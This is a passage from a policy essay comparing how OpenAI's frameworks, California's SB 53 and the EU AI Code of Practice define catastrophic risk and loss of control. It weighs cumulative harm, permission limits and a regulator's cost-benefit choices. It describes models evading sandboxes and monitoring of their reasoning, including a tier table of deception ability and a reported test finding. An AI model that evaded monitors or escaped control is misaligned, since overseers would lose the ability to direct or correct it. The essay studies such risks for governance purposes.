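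Fifteen months earlier, however, OpenAI had warned in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. It then concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left some uses of tools unmonitored. This wasn't an unknown risk of the kind Mowshowitz worries about, because OpenAI had described the pathway, though it misjudged where it would start. The Australian officials who received legal advice in 2014 also had an accurate warning, but OpenAI responded much faster once things went wrong.

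### California's single incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework explaining how they manage "catastrophic risk". The definition of that term therefore determines which risks they must cover.

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a risk counts as catastrophic if a developer could foresee that its advanced model would play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth over $1 billion. Either way, the harm has to come from "a single incident". Serious injuries count toward the first threshold, although people often shorten it to "50 deaths".

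According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, the model must also do one of three things during the incident: help create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal government activity.

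To see the effect on cumulative harm, suppose forty health insurers use the same advanced model to assess claims. Over three years, each insurer gradually stops checking the claims the model rejects, and together they wrongly reject 500,000 claims worth an average of $4,000 each.

| How to count the harm | Amount | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One rejected claim | $4,000 | No |
| All the rejections by one insurer | $50 million | No |
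| All the rejections by all the insurers | $2 billion | Yes |

Only the last row passes the threshold, but three years of decisions by 40 companies are hard to call a single incident. If one faulty update had caused all the rejections on the same day, a lawyer could argue that the update was the incident. The law therefore treats the same total loss differently depending on how it built up.

Removing the words "single incident" wouldn't bring this case within the law. The model is doing what the insurers set it up to do. It isn't evading control or helping anyone build a weapon, and it probably isn't committing a serious crime. To cover cumulative harm, legislators would have to add a new kind of conduct to the list, and perhaps impose duties on insurers as well as developers.

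There are good reasons to tie a duty to an incident. An incident has a date, so a developer can investigate it and a regulator can tell whether the report was late. It is also easier to show that a model contributed to one event than to a trend with many causes. The definition doesn't stop other laws from dealing with wrongly rejected claims, which insurance regulators could already handle.

The legislature didn't treat the law as complete. It found that models from smaller developers may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A similar finding about slow, cumulative harm would at least make someone responsible for watching for it.

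### The European Union's wider approach

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers more kinds of harm. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for developers who sign it.

Every signatory to the Code must assess four "specified systemic risks": attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This loss may come from misalignment, deception, self-improvement or several other causes, and the Code doesn't require that the harm reach 50 victims or come from a single incident.

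This definition covers many ways control might fail, but it always involves losing control of "a model". In Robodebt, officials could have switched off the computer at any time and chose not to. Critch's companies might also be able to switch off their management software, if they were willing to lose their customers. People could therefore lose control of an economy even if every model in it could still be switched off.

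Another part of the Code fits gradual failure better. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four specified ones, drawing on examples that include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and "concentration of power", which Davidson thought more likely than all of humanity losing power. To qualify as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of including a risk, but neither is required. A slow, reversible failure could therefore qualify, although it would fail OpenAI's fifth criterion.

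| | OpenAI's Tracked Categories | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Significant impact on the EU market |
| Must it be sudden? | Only if it is reparable | It must arise from a single incident | No |
| Can the harm be slow and reparable? | No | No, unless it comes from one incident | Yes |
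| Who decides what else to include? | OpenAI | The legislature | The developer, who reports to the AI Office |

The Code requires signatories to develop scenarios for each risk they identify. Its one-sentence rule asks for "appropriate" scenarios, including in their number and level of detail. This leaves the judgement to the developer, whereas the Code specifies the attackers a company must keep away from its weights, down to their budget. The Code uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The two are still close, since risk modelling means specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise.

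This flexibility lets a developer include a scenario that is still rough. It also lets a developer submit one as vague as "society gradually loses control" and call the detail appropriate, at least until the AI Office objects. A developer can also decide that a wider risk isn't systemic and analyze it no further.

The Code handles poor evidence more usefully. Signatories recognise that the precautionary principle matters most where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. For those risks, they agree to consider current adoption rates as well as the direction of research. In the example of the two welfare systems, tests of a model's capabilities miss adoption. Signatories also recognise that evidence leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may disappear before anyone knows it matters, so they have to keep records in advance. These records would also help with slow failures,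 where the important evidence may be several years old.

### OpenAI's exploratory tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of legal requirements. It doesn't replace the first document, which OpenAI (2026) said was still the foundation of its approach. The new framework takes its single-incident wording from California and its four categories of risk from the EU.

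As a result, OpenAI now has to deal with manipulation again, a year after it stopped tracking persuasion. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers watching for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand. The document has a table of tiers for each of the other three categories but not for manipulation.

That seems to conflict with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks and allows other criteria only for risks that a signatory has identified itself. The published framework is a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more. Still, this suggests that when a regulator demands measurements before anyone knows how to make them, a company can either invent a number or admit that it doesn't have one yet. OpenAI's admission is more honest than a made-up threshold would have been, and it shows researchers where work is missing.

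For loss of control, OpenAI does have three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but less well than an expert | Only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitors can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping control |

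OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. Even so, they turn a broad fear into something evaluators can investigate. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Evaluators can now check whether a model does this "reliably" rather than only in some tests, which is the difference between the first two tiers.

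The tiers in OpenAI's table don't measure how much people depend on a model. An obedient model that never deceives anyone and isn't quite as good as an expert would stay in Tier 1, the least worrying tier, even if every tax office, bank and court in the country used it and had dismissed the staff who could do the work without it. Nobody could then reliably direct those institutions without the model.

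The framework also has no category for concentration of power or any of the other wider risks in the Code's list. OpenAI may have considered them and concluded that they weren't systemic. The Code allows developers to count gradual failure as a systemic risk, but so far the published framework of OpenAI, one of the largest developers, doesn't.

### Acting without a full threat model

Some researchers think companies and governments should act before anyone agrees on how control would be lost. The fullest case for this is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Charlotte Stix and three colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in November 2025. They found that existing definitions differ widely in scope and time frame, which makes loss of control hard to prepare for.

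They sort outcomes by severity and duration, from a "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Then they consider how society could become vulnerable to the worse kinds. AI systems might have, or be able to get, the means to cause a disaster and lack only a trigger, which could be a misaligned goal or a malfunction.

Researchers can't yet measure an AI system's goals well, and they disagree about which capabilities matter. So the Playbook recommends limiting three things outside the system:

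- its deployment context, meaning where and for what purpose people use it
- its affordances, meaning the tools and resources within its reach, such as internet access
- its permissions, meaning what it may do without asking

These limits don't depend on a particular pathway, because an AI system that can't reach the payment system can't empty it, whether through malice, a bug or a badly chosen target. Similarly, in the attack tree for model weights, making the file harder to copy out blocked every affordable route.

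OpenAI did something similar after the attack on Hugging Face. Before it had published a full explanation of the incident, it paused any use of its advanced models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece under tighter isolation and with fewer standing privileges. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, goes much further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That proposal doesn't depend on one pathway either, although OpenAI's own framework requires a pathway before the company will track a risk.

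The Playbook's approach would have worked well on Robodebt. Someone who reviewed the computer's permissions in 2015 would have found that it could raise a debt without a human check against a person who hadn't replied. They could have removed that permission without predicting anything about the tribunal or the Ombudsman.

Limits on a single system work less well against the pressure that Critch describes. The deployer sets the system's permissions and has a reason to widen them if it is losing business to a less careful rival. Each change may also look harmless. An insurer might let a model reject claims under $100 without review, then $500, then $2,000, and find a good reason every time. Limits on individual systems don't prevent this unless someone also tracks how they change across the industry.

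The limits don't remove the need for threat models either. Somebody has to decide that emptying a payment system is worse than misfiling an email before restricting the first and allowing the second. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend threat modelling, among other measures.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company or government that hears a vague warning can mistakenly ignore a real threat because it is poorly described, or spend money on a threat that nobody can check. Which mistake is worse depends partly on the kind of response it is considering.

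Suppose a regulator thinks a threat has a 5 per cent chance of being real and would cause €10 billion of harm if it is. The pathway to harm has five steps, and only one is a good place to intervene, but the description is too vague to show which. A safeguard costs €100 million and prevents half the harm, but only if it is placed at the right step. A guess has a one in five chance of being right, so it prevents 10 per cent of the harm on average. A study costing €10 million would identify the right step. The regulator could also restrict the AI system's permissions for €5 million, which would prevent 10 per cent of the harm whichever step matters.

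| Response | Cost | Average harm prevented if the threat is real | Expected net benefit | Worth doing if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €0 | €0 | n/a |
| Put a safeguard at a guessed step | €100 million | €1 billion | −€50 million | 10% |
| Restrict permissions | €5 million | €1 billion | €45 million | 0.5% |
| Pay for the study, then put the safeguard at the right step | €110 million | €5 billion | €140 million | 2.2% |

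A vague threat model means the targeted safeguard is not worthwhile, but it hardly affects the case for restricting permissions. It also makes the study valuable, because knowing the right step lowers the minimum chance at which the safeguard is worthwhile from 10 per cent to just over 2 per cent. If the study would take several years, the regulator could restrict permissions in the meantime.

The 5 per cent is the weak point, because nobody has a reliable probability for gradual loss of control. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand would reject every response in the table. But a possible loss of €10 trillion would justify almost any of them even at that probability. This is a reason to be suspicious of very large numbers attached to very vague stories. There are many such stories, and a regulator can't restrict everything they mention.

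If the harm would be permanent, ignoring a real threat is usually worse than studying a false one, because a wasted study costs only its budget. But spending on an uncheckable threat can continue indefinitely. If a regulator restricts a system and nothing bad happens for ten years, no one can tell from that record whether the restriction worked or the threat never existed. Meanwhile, the staff who enforce the restriction can't work on anything else. OpenAI similarly justifies its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

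Being able to check progress against a threat isn't enough either. Researchers who studied attacks that make tiny changes to images could measure their progress precisely, but they had trouble identifying anyone who would carry out such an attack.

A regulator can limit the second mistake by deciding at the start what would end the restriction. The regulator might require the insurers to have a person review every rejected claim over $500 for two years. It might also have a separate team recheck a random 2,000 rejections from before the rule and 2,000 from after it. If the share of wrong rejections is the same in both samples, the regulator can drop the rule and spend the money elsewhere.
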